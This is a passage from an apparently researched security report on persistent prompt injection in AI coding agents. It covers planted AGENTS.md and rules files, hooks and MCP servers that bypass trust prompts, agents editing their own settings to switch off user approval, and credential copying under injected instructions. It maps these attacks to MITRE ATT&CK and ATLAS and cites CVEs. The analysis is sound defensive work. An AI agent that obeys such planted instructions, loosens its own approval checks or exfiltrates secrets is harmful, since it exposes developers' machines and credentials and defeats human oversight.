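2. The agent started again with an unrelated task, such as summarizing the project. The program checked whether the harness loaded the copied instruction, and whether the agent followed it.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the harness loaded the copied text on 1,315 routes (about 75%), and the agent also followed it on 1,034 (59%). A smaller OpenAI model gave almost the same totals. Claude Code, tested with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, loaded the text on 36 of its 51 routes and followed it on 31. The tested version, 2.1.88, came after the release that removed memories from the system prompt, so that narrower fix had not stopped this kind of attack.

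These are shares of routes, not the chance that a hostile web page will take over an agent. Many routes began in a project or configuration file, which is likely to be more credible to an agent than a web page. The copied instruction was also harmless, such as adding a tag to the reply, so models were unlikely to refuse it. However, Li and colleagues used simple, automatically generated instructions and regard the confirmed routes as a lower bound.

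OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and new versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline included mitigations. OpenAI had planned no changes after NVIDIA's report. Its argument then was based on compromised dependencies and does not apply to this attack, because the attacker can start with only text and, on some routes, end up running commands on the victim's machine.

### Conflicting evidence on how easily agents do this

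In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) tested Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop on malicious GitHub issues (issues are the bug reports and requests that people post on a project's page). They produced 696 malicious variants of six real issues from two Python projects. They ran each variant on six combinations of agent and model, and the agents carried out the attacker's request in 66.5% of the 4,176 runs.

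The overall figure is the plain average of the rates for four kinds of attack, only one of which concerns instruction files, so it understates how often agents edited those files. In that attack, the issue contained instructions to change a file such as CLAUDE.md or Cursor's rules so that the agent would stop asking for confirmation. Agents made the change in 84.7% of runs (Vaughan 2026, *IssueTrojanBench*). The rates for the other attacks were 96.6% for installing a disguised package, 59.8% for creating a hidden script and 24.9% for overloading the machine.

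*Bad Memory*, a University of Washington paper, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Gadgil and colleagues tried to use untrusted outside content to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own memory files, and found that such attacks "do not trivially succeed". They suggest that the agents treat these files as more privileged than outside text. Their main experiments test whether agents follow hostile text in these files, so they planted it themselves.

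| Study | Where the hostile text was | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | In an issue the user wanted resolved, or material delivered with it | The agent edited the file | 84.7% of runs |
| Gadgil and colleagues | In untrusted outside content | The agent overwrote its memory files | Not easily achieved; no rate given |
| Li and colleagues, with GPT-5.5 | In any less trusted source, including project files | The harness loaded the copied text in a later run | About 75% of routes |

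The difference between models does not explain the conflict. Singh and colleagues found Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 more selective than the two OpenAI models, with an overall rate of 41.1%. But Hyrax's *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026) reports results for Sonnet 4.6 in both Cursor and Claude Code, so each of the three models accounted for a third of the runs. For the average to reach 84.7%, Sonnet 4.6 must have edited the instruction file in at least 54% of its runs, even if both OpenAI models did so every time. Gadgil and colleagues used different models from the same two companies, some older and some newer.

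A better explanation is that the benchmark's hostile text was part of the task the agent was given. A developer who asks an agent to resolve an issue wants it to do what the issue describes, which often includes changing project files. The developer hasn't asked the agent to follow instructions on a web page it opens while doing something else, so a request there to rewrite the agent's memory looks out of place. This would explain why the results differ, but nobody has yet tested the same instruction on the same model in both an issue and a web page.

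The agents in the benchmark also worked autonomously, Vaughan notes, so nobody was there to reject a suspicious edit. The models blocked all 1,400 of the runs that were stopped, mostly by refusing outright, and the harnesses blocked none. This partly reflects the setup, because asking for approval is one of a harness's main protections and has little use in an autonomous run. Labeling untrusted text in the prompt also helped little.

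Both results rest on limited evidence. The finding from Gadgil and colleagues comes from an initial exploration, which they mention in a footnote without giving the number or kind of attempts. The benchmark is larger, but Promptfoo cautions in *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* that all its variants come from six issues and that every run used the same developer request. Five of the six ways of delivering the text had exactly the same success rate, 72.2%, and Sonnet 4.6 had the same overall rate in Cursor as in Claude Code. It seems that the model and the type of attack determined almost every outcome, and that most variants of an issue gave the same result. The 4,176 runs therefore provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

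The benchmark also counted the edit as a success regardless of what happened next. A line in CLAUDE.md that tells the agent to skip confirmations does not disable the approval prompts that the harness enforces, but it may make the model less careful or lead it to stop asking for confirmation when the harness does not require it.

On balance, the evidence supports treating an agent as a possible writer of hostile instructions when it works from text that strangers can post, particularly if the agent is unsupervised. The risk is probably lower for web pages the agent comes across incidentally, but the evidence for that comes from a footnote.

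### One agent editing another's files

A harness can prevent some of these edits by denying the agent access to its own settings. Makers added this protection after Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes Embrace The Red, found that GitHub Copilot could edit its own settings and turn off user approvals (Willison, 2025). The protection usually covers only the product's own files, though many developers run several coding agents in the same folder. A second agent may therefore still be able to change the first one's settings. In September 2025, Rehberger showed that hostile text could lead one agent to loosen the restrictions on another, which he named cross-agent privilege escalation.

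Kaplan (2026) found the same technique before learning of Rehberger's work, and argues in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* that it remains effective even as agents get better at protecting themselves. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own privileges. Here the deputy is an agent allowed to edit files in the project, and its harness may treat another product's rules like any other text file.

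Vaughan reports that Codex's command-line version keeps three folders read-only even when the agent may write to the rest of the project: its own settings folder, Git's folder, and a shared folder for agents. Claude Code's and Cursor's folders are not among them. Fewer agents protect their own configuration files than Willison's account suggests. Li and colleagues found that ten of the twelve agents they studied could change their own configuration files with auto-approval on. Only Claude Code and Aider required the user's consent.

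Shared formats make the problem larger because one agent can influence another without touching that product's private files. Nine of the twelve harnesses load skills from the same folder in the user's home directory, and nearly all major agents now read AGENTS.md. If one agent writes a malicious instruction in either place during an unsupervised run, a more cautious agent may later load it as the developer's own.

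## Persistence as MITRE ATT&amp;CK and ATLAS describe it

In security, persistence means that an attacker keeps access to a system after the first break-in. Security teams routinely search machines for known persistence methods, most of which are much older than coding agents. A team can add a hostile AGENTS.md to its existing checks if the file works like one of these methods, but some of those checks will miss it if it works differently. MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, publishes the standard catalogs of attack methods.

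### The two catalogs

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK, its main catalog, as a knowledge base "grounded in real-world observations". In ATT&CK, a tactic is a goal the attacker has at some stage, such as getting in, running code or stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of reaching that goal. For example, phishing is a technique for the tactic called Initial Access. Each technique has a number, and many have numbered sub-techniques, such as phishing with an attachment or with a link. A technique that serves two goals appears under both.

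The current version of ATT&CK, v20, came out on 13 October 2026. Its Enterprise section, which covers company systems, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to the October edition of MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). Rees warns in the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* that attackers skip some tactics and return to others, so the tactics are not a strict timeline.

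ATLAS applies the same structure to attacks on AI systems. Fourteen of the 16 tactics in MITRE ATLAS (2026) correspond to a tactic in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. ATLAS grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, and only "realized" means somebody has used the technique in a real attack. A technique's entry in ATLAS is therefore weaker evidence of a present danger than an entry in ATT&CK.

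### Access or influence

MITRE ATT&CK defines Persistence as the techniques attackers use to keep access "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". The definition includes configuration changes that help them keep a foothold. A hostile line in an instruction file survives a restart and a new password, and adding that line is a configuration change in the ordinary sense.

It is less clear that the line gives anyone access. A conventional backdoor is a program that lets the attacker back into the machine. A line in AGENTS.md influences what an agent does later, but the attacker may have no further contact with the machine. For instance, the rule in Pillar Security's Rules File Backdoor made the assistant add an outside script to the web pages it generated, but didn't give the researchers a way into the developer's computer.

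This objection has some force when a rule only makes the agent write worse code, but it is much weaker when the agent can run commands and reach the internet. An ATLAS entry from January 2026, AI Agent (AML.T0108), describes attackers who use the victim's agent for command and control, meaning that the agent fetches and runs their commands. They can keep that control through the agent's configuration or context. The planted text then acts as a backdoor, although the attacker still depends on the model following the text.

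### Older ways of staying on a machine

Five established techniques resemble a planted instruction file in some way. Three are sub-techniques whose parent techniques are all still listed under Persistence in Rees's copy of v20.

| Technique | What triggers it | What the attacker needs | Nearest equivalent for a coding agent | Where the likeness ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell startup files (T1546.004) | The user opens a command line or logs in remotely | Write access to the user's startup scripts, or administrator rights for the system's | A personal or machine-wide CLAUDE.md | The shell runs commands; the model interprets text |
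| Logon autostart (T1547.001) | The user logs in to Windows | The ability to add a program to the startup folder or an entry to the registry | An AGENTS.md that loads at launch | The file does nothing until someone starts an agent where it applies |
| Event-triggered execution (T1546) | An event, such as a logon or the start of a certain program | The ability to attach a command to the event | A rule tied to a file type, or a microagent tied to a keyword | The event only adds text to the context |
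| Editor extensions (T1176.002) | The editor starts | A user who installs the extension, or a way to add it directly | A skill | The full skill loads only when a task seems to call for it |
| Altered host software (T1554) | Someone runs the altered program | The ability to modify the program's file | An agent that works under hostile rules | The agent's own program is unchanged |

Shell startup files are the closest match to instruction files. A shell is the program behind a command line, and it runs certain scripts whenever it starts. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Event Triggered Execution*, some of these scripts apply to the whole system and usually require administrator rights to change, while others are in the user's home folder and require only that user's rights. Claude Code's instruction files are divided in much the same way. In both cases, the attacker edits a small text file that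 the owner wrote once and seldom rereads.

The bash shell looks for three personal login scripts in a fixed order and runs only the first one it finds, whereas most harnesses load every instruction file that applies.

Attackers have used shell startup files for years, and the ATT&CK entry lists six malicious programs, groups and campaigns as examples. Cisco's malicious package changed a shell startup file to keep Claude Code's poisoned memory switched on. When an attacker combines the two methods this way, a cleanup that looks for only one of them will be incomplete.

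According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Boot or Logon Autostart Execution*, a program that starts automatically at logon runs with the permissions of the user who logged in. A coding agent usually has its user's permissions too, so a line planted in an instruction file can have wide effects without any further break-in. But users log in every day, while a hostile instruction file can sit in a project for years without causing harm if nobody opens the project with an agent.

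Rules that load only under some condition resemble event-triggered execution. Hooks, which the next section covers, resemble it more closely because the harness itself runs a hook's command when the event occurs, whereas a keyword that loads a microagent only gives the model more text, which it may or may not act on. In October 2025, ATLAS added an entry for prompt injections that take effect only when triggered.

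Skills are more like editor extensions. MITRE ATT&CK's *Software Extensions* (2025) notes that users typically establish trust in an extension by installing it, after which it runs at every launch. Similarly, Schmotz and colleagues approved a skill once, and it later uploaded their presentation. MITRE's advice includes keeping a list of permitted extensions and installing only from verifiable sources. A company could apply both measures to skills with little change.

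Altered host software is the loosest comparison of the five. ATT&CK's examples include web browsers and clients for email and remote login. The victim keeps using a familiar program after the attacker has changed it. A developer whose agent follows hostile rules is in a similar position, and may rely on the agent's summary of its own work. However, the agent's program file is unchanged, so a tool that looks for tampered programs will find nothing wrong.

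### Where the comparison breaks down

All five techniques end with a computer running code, which security software can recognize or watch. An instruction file contains only ordinary sentences.

MITRE suggests detecting an altered shell script by looking for a change to the script followed by an unusual program or network connection at the next login. This approach would work poorly for AGENTS.md files because developers and agents routinely edit them, and what the agent does after an edit, such as reading files, running commands and writing code, is also normal.

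The effect is also probabilistic, because the model may not follow an instruction that the harness has loaded. In Li and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.5, the agent followed harmless copied instructions on about 79% of the routes where the harness had loaded them.

Persistence partly makes up for this unreliability, because the attacker gets another chance in every session. If the model obeys with probability p and the sessions are independent, the chance that it obeys at least once in n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A line that works 5% of the time would then have about a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 sessions. Real sessions are not independent, since a model that refuses a line once will probably refuse it again, so the true figure is lower. The chance of success could rise suddenly if the user switches to a different model. A low success rate in a single trial is therefore less reassuring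 for an instruction file than for a web page that the agent visits once.

Version control can carry a planted file to more machines. A shell startup file normally affects one account or one machine, and wiping the machine removes it. A hostile AGENTS.md in a shared project also reaches colleagues, and a developer who wipes a laptop gets the file back when they download the project again. ATT&CK has a separate tactic, Lateral Movement, for attackers who spread to other systems, but here much of that spread happens when colleagues download the project for their normal work.

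Git helps defenders by recording each committed change to an instruction file, with a date and a stated author, and by letting them restore the earlier text. A personal startup script seldom has such a history. Defenders lose this advantage when the instruction file is untracked, as in NVIDIA's demonstration, or when it sits in the user's home folder outside any project.

### Why a supply-chain compromise is not persistence

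ATT&CK lists Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) under Initial Access. The technique covers how hostile material reaches the victim, not how it stays there. For example, a poisoned package can steal a password during installation and then delete itself, which gives the attacker initial access without persistence.

NVIDIA's demonstration keeps the two apart. The malicious library was the way in, and the AGENTS.md that it wrote was the means of staying.

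Entry and persistence are harder to tell apart when a developer clones a repository that already contains hostile rules. The same file provides both, because the harness loads it again in later sessions. A malicious skill also does both. The threat model for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, lists malicious skill installation, poisoned skill updates and tampering with the agent's configuration under ATLAS's Persistence tactic. This is reasonable, because an installed skill remains available in later sessions. But the installation is also how the attacker gets in, and a team that classifies it only under Persistence could neglect the checks needed before the download.

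An update can introduce the hostile text long after those checks. ATLAS calls this an AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109) and grades it "realized". The attacker publishes a legitimate component, waits for people to adopt it, and then releases a malicious version, because users tend to examine a component most closely when first deciding whether to adopt it.

### The ATLAS entries for agents

ATLAS's definition of persistence closely follows ATT&CK's but adds that attackers often leave behind poisoned training data or manipulated models, which reflects the framework's original focus. Neither category includes a line of text in a developer's folder, which changes an agent's behavior without changing the model.

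The gap narrowed in October 2025, when ATLAS published its first techniques specific to agents. Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, worked with MITRE on the 14 techniques and sub-techniques, drawing on its own research and other published work. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists them, two of which directly concern persistence.

In AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080), an attacker manipulates the text that an agent's model uses, to change the agent's behavior persistently. The technique has two sub-techniques. In Memory (AML.T0080.000), the attacker gets a false preference or a malicious instruction into the store that a product keeps between sessions. In Thread (AML.T0080.001), the instruction stays in one conversation and affects the rest of it. A thread can run over several sessions, and in a shared channel one person's message can affect how the agent treats other people.

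Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) covers changes to an agent's configuration files. ATLAS's examples include altering the system prompt, replacing knowledge sources, changing the settings of connected tools and turning off human approval. These changes outlast any single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration.

Neither entry mentions AGENTS.md or rules files, and project instructions fall somewhat awkwardly between them. ATLAS describes memory as a "user-specific database" that people control through normal conversation, whereas a rules file belongs to a team. A rules file is closer to configuration, but its effect comes through the model's context. The attacks from earlier sections match the entries unevenly:

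| Attack | Closest ATLAS entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's package overwrites memory files | Memory (AML.T0080.000) | Good, though a script wrote the text, not a conversation |
| Cisco's package changes global settings | Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | Good |
| NVIDIA's library writes a new AGENTS.md | Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | Fair, if AGENTS.md counts as a configuration file |
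| A cloned repository contains hostile rules | Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | Weak, because nobody modified the victim's files |
| A published skill contains a hostile line | Definition and Instructions (AML.T0110.000) | Good, because the entry names skill instruction files |

The last entry dates from 31 July 2026 and belongs to AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110). It states more clearly than any other ATLAS entry that a file of plain instructions can be the attack, and it notes that the model may receive text that a human reviewer can't see. ATLAS grades it "demonstrated", the same as AML.T0080 and AML.T0081. The broader tool poisoning technique, which also covers malicious code inside tools, is graded "realized".

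Few defenses are linked to these labels yet. The US National Security Agency funds D3FEND, MITRE's catalog of defensive measures, which connects attacks to defenses through artifacts, the digital objects that both involve, such as a file or a network connection. In August 2026, D3FEND listed no artifacts for AML.T0081 (*Modify AI Agent Configuration*) or AML.T0080 (*AI Agent Context Poisoning*), although a configuration file would be the obvious one for AML.T0081. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS data, lists no mitigations for AML.T0081 and one for AML.T0080.

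For shell startup files, by contrast, ATT&CK offers a detection strategy and a mitigation, which is to let only certain administrators change the files. Teams could restrict instruction files the same way, but this would be more disruptive because developers and agents revise them far more often than anyone revises a startup script. The D3FEND pages are empty because nobody has filled in the connections, so they are not evidence that no defense exists.

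Practical exercises are also at an early stage. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a research center that MITRE operates, has begun scripting simulated attacks on AI systems so that defenders can practice. Its initial scenarios included prompt injection against companies' chatbots, which differ considerably from agents that edit code and keep their instructions in files.

### The Rules File Backdoor in ATLAS's terms

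A single attack usually takes several labels. Going by ATLAS's definitions, the Rules File Backdoor divides as follows:

1. An attacker posts the rules file where developers will find it. This is Stage Capabilities (AML.T0079), which includes putting prompt injections on services such as GitHub.
2. The visible text looks like ordinary advice on writing web pages. This fits Masquerading (AML.T0074), which covers making something appear legitimate to users or security tools.
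3. A developer adds the file to a project. This is the point of entry, and AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) is the natural label.
4. The harness loads the file, and the model follows the hidden instruction. This is LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), in its indirect form because the developer did not type the instruction.
5. The file stays in the project and loads again in later sessions. Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) is the closest label.

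The labels in the last two steps are open to argument. Lee and colleagues count attacks through rules files as direct prompt injection. In the final step, the developer changed the configuration by adding the file, and the attacker only wrote its contents. An analyst who reads AML.T0081 strictly could therefore leave the attack without any persistence label, even though the file affects every later session. Two companies could count the same attack differently, which is a reason for caution with any statistics built on these labels.

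### What ATT&CK added in 2026

ATT&CK had little on attacks against AI agents until two releases this year, neither of which added a persistence technique for instruction files.

Version 19 of MITRE ATT&CK came out on 28 April. One of its biggest changes, according to the April edition of ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), was to split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Cymulate, a company that sells attack simulations, says Stealth covers blending in to avoid detection, while Defense Impairment covers disabling or breaking security controls.

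An attacker can use an instruction file for Stealth, by hiding a sentence in invisible characters, or for something closer to Defense Impairment, by changing an agent's settings so that it no longer asks for approval. ATLAS had not split Defense Evasion this way in its July data. PromptRiskDB's copy lists AML.T0081 under both Persistence and Defense Evasion, and ATLAS links its Defense Evasion tactic to the ATT&CK number that now belongs to Stealth. A reader who follows that link from an entry about switching off safeguards will therefore arrive at Stealth, which is about hiding.

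Version 19 also added an entry on invisible Unicode characters. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, attackers use these characters to get past visual inspection and basic automated analysis. Most of the description concerns concealed code, but it also mentions AI prompt injections hidden in emails and documents. It doesn't mention rules files, though its references include an article on hidden prompts in code repositories and one by Idan Habler, the Cisco researcher who described MemoryTrap. The entry covers only concealment, and a hostile rule would persist just as well without it.

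In Rees's copy, version 20 adds two techniques under Execution, Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699). Indirect Prompt Injection is the natural label for an agent that obeys a hostile AGENTS.md. Execution describes the model acting on the text, but not the months that the file stays in the project.

Rees marks no new technique or sub-technique under Persistence. For now, a team that uses ATT&CK could record the agent's behavior as T1698 and classify the file under either an older persistence technique, applied more broadly than usual, or AML.T0081 from ATLAS. AML.T0081 seems the better choice, because investigators following T1546 or related techniques would look for commands and programs instead of the paragraph of text they need to find.

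### OWASP's categories

OWASP groups risks by the weakness in the application instead of the attacker's goal. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, has no category called persistence. A planted instruction file could come under Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) if it arrived with a repository or a skill, or under Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) if an agent copied the text in from elsewhere. When the agent acts on it, Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) also applies. These categories are more useful to a harness designer deciding which files to trust than to an investigator trying to learn what an attacker left behind.

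## Configuration files that run commands, and the prompts meant to stop them

A malicious instruction in AGENTS.md works only if the model acts on it. The same project folders usually hold configuration files, and the harness runs the commands in those files itself, so an attacker who can write to them doesn't need to influence the model. The main protection is a prompt that asks the user whether to trust the project.

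### Files that need no persuasion

Four kinds of configuration matter most:

- Settings files decide what the agent may do without asking. They can also set environment values for the programs it starts, and name helper commands, such as one that fetches a login key.
- Hooks, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, "execute automatically at specific points in Claude Code's lifecycle", for instance when a session starts or just before the agent uses a tool.
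- Editor tasks can run commands as soon as the developer opens the folder.
- MCP registrations list the MCP servers the agent should use. A remote server sits elsewhere on the network, but a local one is a program that the harness starts on the developer's own machine.

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules, so a line in CLAUDE.md can't loosen them. Likewise, even the most cautious model can't stop a command that the harness runs on its own.

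Datadog Security Labs' *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review* reports that a trusted project could run code without a hook, before the developer had typed anything, in both products tested, Codex 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185. As soon as the user trusted the folder, Codex started a local MCP server that the project had registered. Claude Code runs Git at startup to learn about the repository, and the project's environment settings made it run a program from the repository instead. Both attacks ran before the model had responded or the user had approved a command, so training the model to resist prompt injection would not have helped.

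### How one sentence can become a standing permission

The two kinds of file meet when an agent can edit its own settings. An attack then goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent reads hostile text, perhaps in a source file, that asks for a change to the settings.
2. The agent makes the change, which looks to the harness like any other file edit.
3. The new setting turns off the question that the harness would have asked before running a command.
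4. The harness stops asking, in this session and in later ones, even if somebody has since deleted the hostile text.

After some configuration edits, the model still has to choose the harmful commands, but if the edit adds a hook or an MCP server, the commands can run without any further choice by the model. Anthropic says that Claude Code watches its settings files and reloads permissions and hooks during a session, so a change to them can take effect immediately.

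Rehberger found a flaw of this kind in GitHub Copilot. Text hidden in a project's source files could lead Copilot to turn on auto-approval of terminal commands in the editor's workspace settings. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* gives the flaw's number in the public catalog of software flaws as CVE-2025-62222, while other accounts give CVE-2025-53773. Published accounts don't resolve the conflict, so anyone checking whether an installation is safe should look up both numbers.

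Claude Code guards against this attack by not auto-approving edits to protected paths, including its own settings folder and VS Code's, unless the user has made it possible to bypass permissions in that session. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a project's settings file also can't start a session in either of the two most permissive modes. The file can still start a terminal session in a mode that accepts file edits without asking, so a repository can still affect how closely the user supervises the agent.

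### What a trust prompt asks, and what the answer covers

Anthropic documents the sequence for Claude Code in detail:

1. When a developer starts an interactive session in an unfamiliar folder, a dialog asks whether they trust it. Anthropic says the dialog lists the permission rules and extra folders that the project's settings would grant. Rules that only restrict the agent apply without any trust.
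2. If the developer accepts, the answer covers the whole Git repository, apart from any other repository nested inside it. Outside Git, it covers the folder and its subfolders. In the home folder, it lasts for one session.
3. MCP servers that the project registers have a separate approval prompt.
4. In Manual mode, the harness then asks before the agent edits a file or runs a command, apart from a built-in set of read-only commands. The user can choose not to be asked again. For file edits, that choice lasts until the session ends. For a shell command, it lasts permanently in that project.

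The last point matters for persistence because a developer may approve a command hastily and never be asked about it again. The saved rule may also be too broad, as in the test by Schmotz and colleagues. Anthropic warns that some development tools run whatever command follows their name, so a broad rule for such a tool approves all of those commands.

*TrustFall* (Utevsky, May 2026) showed that a project's own settings could bypass the separate prompt about MCP servers. In Claude Code 2.1.129, a cloned repository could both register and approve a server, so the server started once the user accepted the general trust dialog. Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. Utevsky found that Gemini CLI and the command-line versions of Cursor and Copilot also started a project's servers after a single acceptance, and that all four tools had "trust" selected by default.

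### Whether a later change brings a new question

The files in a project keep changing after the user has answered the trust prompt. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI loaded changed configuration files in trusted folders without a new prompt. An attacker could wait until a team had trusted a harmless project, then change the command behind a registered server in an ordinary commit. The next developer to download the update and open the agent would run the new command. Mindgard found nine more such routes in Claude Code, all through files that Git tracks. Some allowed an attacker to run commands, and others led to leaked data or prompt injection.

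Mindgard reported this to the three makers in February 2026, and none of them treated it as a flaw to fix. Codex has nevertheless fixed part of the problem. Since version 0.129.0, it has recorded a fingerprint of each hook's definition and skipped the hook until the user has reviewed that exact definition. Datadog Security Labs notes that the review does not cover the contents of a script that the hook calls, so an attacker could change the script without changing the definition.

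| Product | What it asks | What a "yes" covers | New question after a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Whether to trust the folder, then whether to use the project's MCP servers | The whole repository | No, in Mindgard's tests |
| Codex | Whether to trust the project, then whether to trust each hook | The project, except its hooks | Yes for hook definitions; no for MCP servers |
| Cursor | In the editor, nothing about the folder by default; on the command line, a trust question with a general warning about MCP servers | On the command line, the folder and its MCP servers | Yes for MCP servers |
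| VS Code | Whether to trust the folder's authors | The folder and everything inside it | Yes for MCP servers |

If the user declines, VS Code disables or limits the terminal, tasks, debugging, workspace settings and extensions as well as agents. This broad restriction at least treats all the ways a project can run code as one problem. Codex's second question covers only hooks, so Datadog looked for another route and found the MCP registration.

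### When nobody is asked

Many sessions now run with few or no permission prompts. Since version 2.1.228, Claude Code has started by default in auto mode on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it judges unsafe. Enterprise customers and developers who pay through an API key still start in Manual mode. Auto mode spares users repetitive prompts, but the check again depends on a model's judgment, whereas a rule that forbids a command applies in every mode.

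Another common form of auto-approval is a list of approved commands, which works only if the program enforces it correctly. In Cursor before version 2.3, commands built into the shell could bypass the list even when it was empty (CVE-2026-22708).

Codex has a non-interactive mode for automated jobs, when nobody is there to answer prompts. *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (Waizman, 2026) describes how the security company Backslash tested this mode. The researchers added an instruction to a project's AGENTS.md to copy the developer's cloud credentials before every task, then asked Codex for a greeting. Codex copied the credentials and gave the greeting. In interactive mode, the harness would have asked before running the command.

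Waizman concludes that Codex's safeguards depended on the mode it ran in, when they should have been the same in every mode. This is accurate but a little unfair, because a mode for unattended work can't wait for an answer and can only refuse or go ahead. It is more telling that Codex restricted where the agent could write but not what it could read, since a limit on reading would work with nobody present. Codex's network access was off by default, so the copied credentials would have stayed on the machine unless the user had turned on network access or the attacker had another way to collect them.

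Current versions of Codex refuse commands that target a known credential file. Waizman points out that an attacker could disguise the target or split the operation into steps, and that Codex's behavior still depends on the mode. Waizman does not report how many times the test was run, so the test shows that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was.

Claude Code's non-interactive runs never show the trust dialog either. Utevsky used a test repository to demonstrate the risk to automated build systems, which often run an agent on each pull request. Anthropic's official GitHub add-on for Claude Code automatically enabled a project's MCP servers, so registering a server in the repository was enough to run a program on the build machine. The program sent out the machine's environment variables, including a dummy secret that Utevsky had planted. On a real build machine, those variables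 may include the keys for releasing software, and the pull request may come from a stranger.

According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, when Gemini CLI's folder-trust feature is on, the tool stops with an error if the folder is untrusted and it can't display a dialog. Whoever set up the job must explicitly override this for it to run. Claude Code does the same for sessions that a script starts in the background, but not for ordinary non-interactive runs. For those, Anthropic tells users to decide beforehand what a repository they didn't write may run, and offers options to ignore the project's settings and servers.

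### Patched flaws and the IDEsaster survey

Several of the flaws that makers have patched let a project act before the user could approve or refuse. In Claude Code, CVE-2025-65099 let a hostile configuration file run code before the trust dialog appeared, even if the developer had not typed a prompt or turned on auto-approval. The three Claude Code flaws in the table below, taken from Utevsky's list, also involve settings that a repository can supply.

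Another class of vulnerability requires both hostile rules and permissive settings. In CVE-2025-61592, Cursor automatically loaded a project's rules, which could instruct the model to run commands, and permissive settings let those commands run without the user's approval.

| Product and number | Cause | Affected versions or fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, CVE-2025-61592 | Automatically loaded rules combined with permissive settings | 1.7 and earlier |
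| Cursor, CVE-2025-54136 | Approval of an MCP server was tied to its name, not its command | Patched 13 days after disclosure |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | A project's MCP servers started before the trust dialog | Since 1.0.111, they wait for the dialog |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 | A project setting could redirect the agent's traffic to an attacker | Since 2.0.65, project files can't set it |
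| Claude Code, CVE-2026-33068 | A project setting could skip the trust dialog | Since 2.1.53, project files can't set it |

Utevsky objects that Anthropic fixed each setting as somebody reported it and never reviewed the general practice of accepting powerful settings from a project. The sequence of fixes supports this. All three came within six months, and the first made servers wait for the dialog, but Utevsky later started those same servers with a single keypress.

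Products from several companies have this problem. In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a collection of more than 30 flaws in code editors with built-in agents, found over about six months. Twenty-four have CVE numbers. The affected products include Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code and Cline. Marzouk told The Hacker News (2025) that the most surprising finding was that several "universal attack chains" worked against every such editor tested.

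The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate features of the editors. A feature that was safe when only a person could use it may be dangerous once an agent can use it too, which helps explain why Marzouk found so many flaws. The count is little help in estimating how often attackers succeed, because Marzouk was looking for flaws and did not measure attacks. But it is good evidence that the weakness comes from a shared design rather than one maker's carelessness.

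### Does trusting a folder mean accepting everything in it?

Anthropic told Utevsky that accepting the trust dialog means consenting to the project's full configuration. On this view, it is a security flaw for a program to start before the dialog, but by design if it starts afterwards. Anthropic also told Mindgard that trust extends to whatever the repository later contains, and that users should rely on code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI argued that repeated prompts would tire users, particularly if several tools each showed their own. Google said the behavior was intended.

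The makers have a good case, because building or testing a trusted project runs its code anyway. Datadog similarly advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script.

Utevsky accepts Anthropic's boundary but argues that users don't know what they are consenting to. The dialog in version 2.1.129 asked whether the user had created the project or trusted it, and said that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". But an MCP server can read anything the user's account can, including keys and other projects. An older dialog warned about MCP servers and let users trust the folder without enabling them, but Anthropic removed the warning in version 2.1.

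Newer versions partly address this complaint. In addition to permission rules, Claude Code now shows hooks and helper commands when a user moves a running session into an untrusted folder. Gemini CLI already named each MCP server in its dialog. These lists help, but a developer who sees a script's name still doesn't know what the script does. Datadog also points out that a reviewer has to find every hiding place, while an attacker needs only one.

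The objection about later changes seems stronger. Someone who trusts a project has not judged a contractor who joins later, or a thief who later steals a colleague's password. Code review is a weak substitute, because a reviewer may not know that a one-word change in a configuration file starts a different program. Mindgard argues that new prompts would not tire users, because these files rarely change once a project is set up. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible for hooks and server registrations. Cursor and VS Code already prompt users again about changed servers, and OpenAI's product does so for changed hooks, which makes it hard for OpenAI to object to the principle.

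The same argument works less well for instruction files. Mindgard counts them among the dangerous files in a project, but its proposed minimum fix would require new approval only for changes to executable configuration and the files it refers to. Teams and their agents revise AGENTS.md far more often than they register a server, so if every revision triggered a prompt, people would soon accept the prompts without reading them.

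## Attacks found in real use

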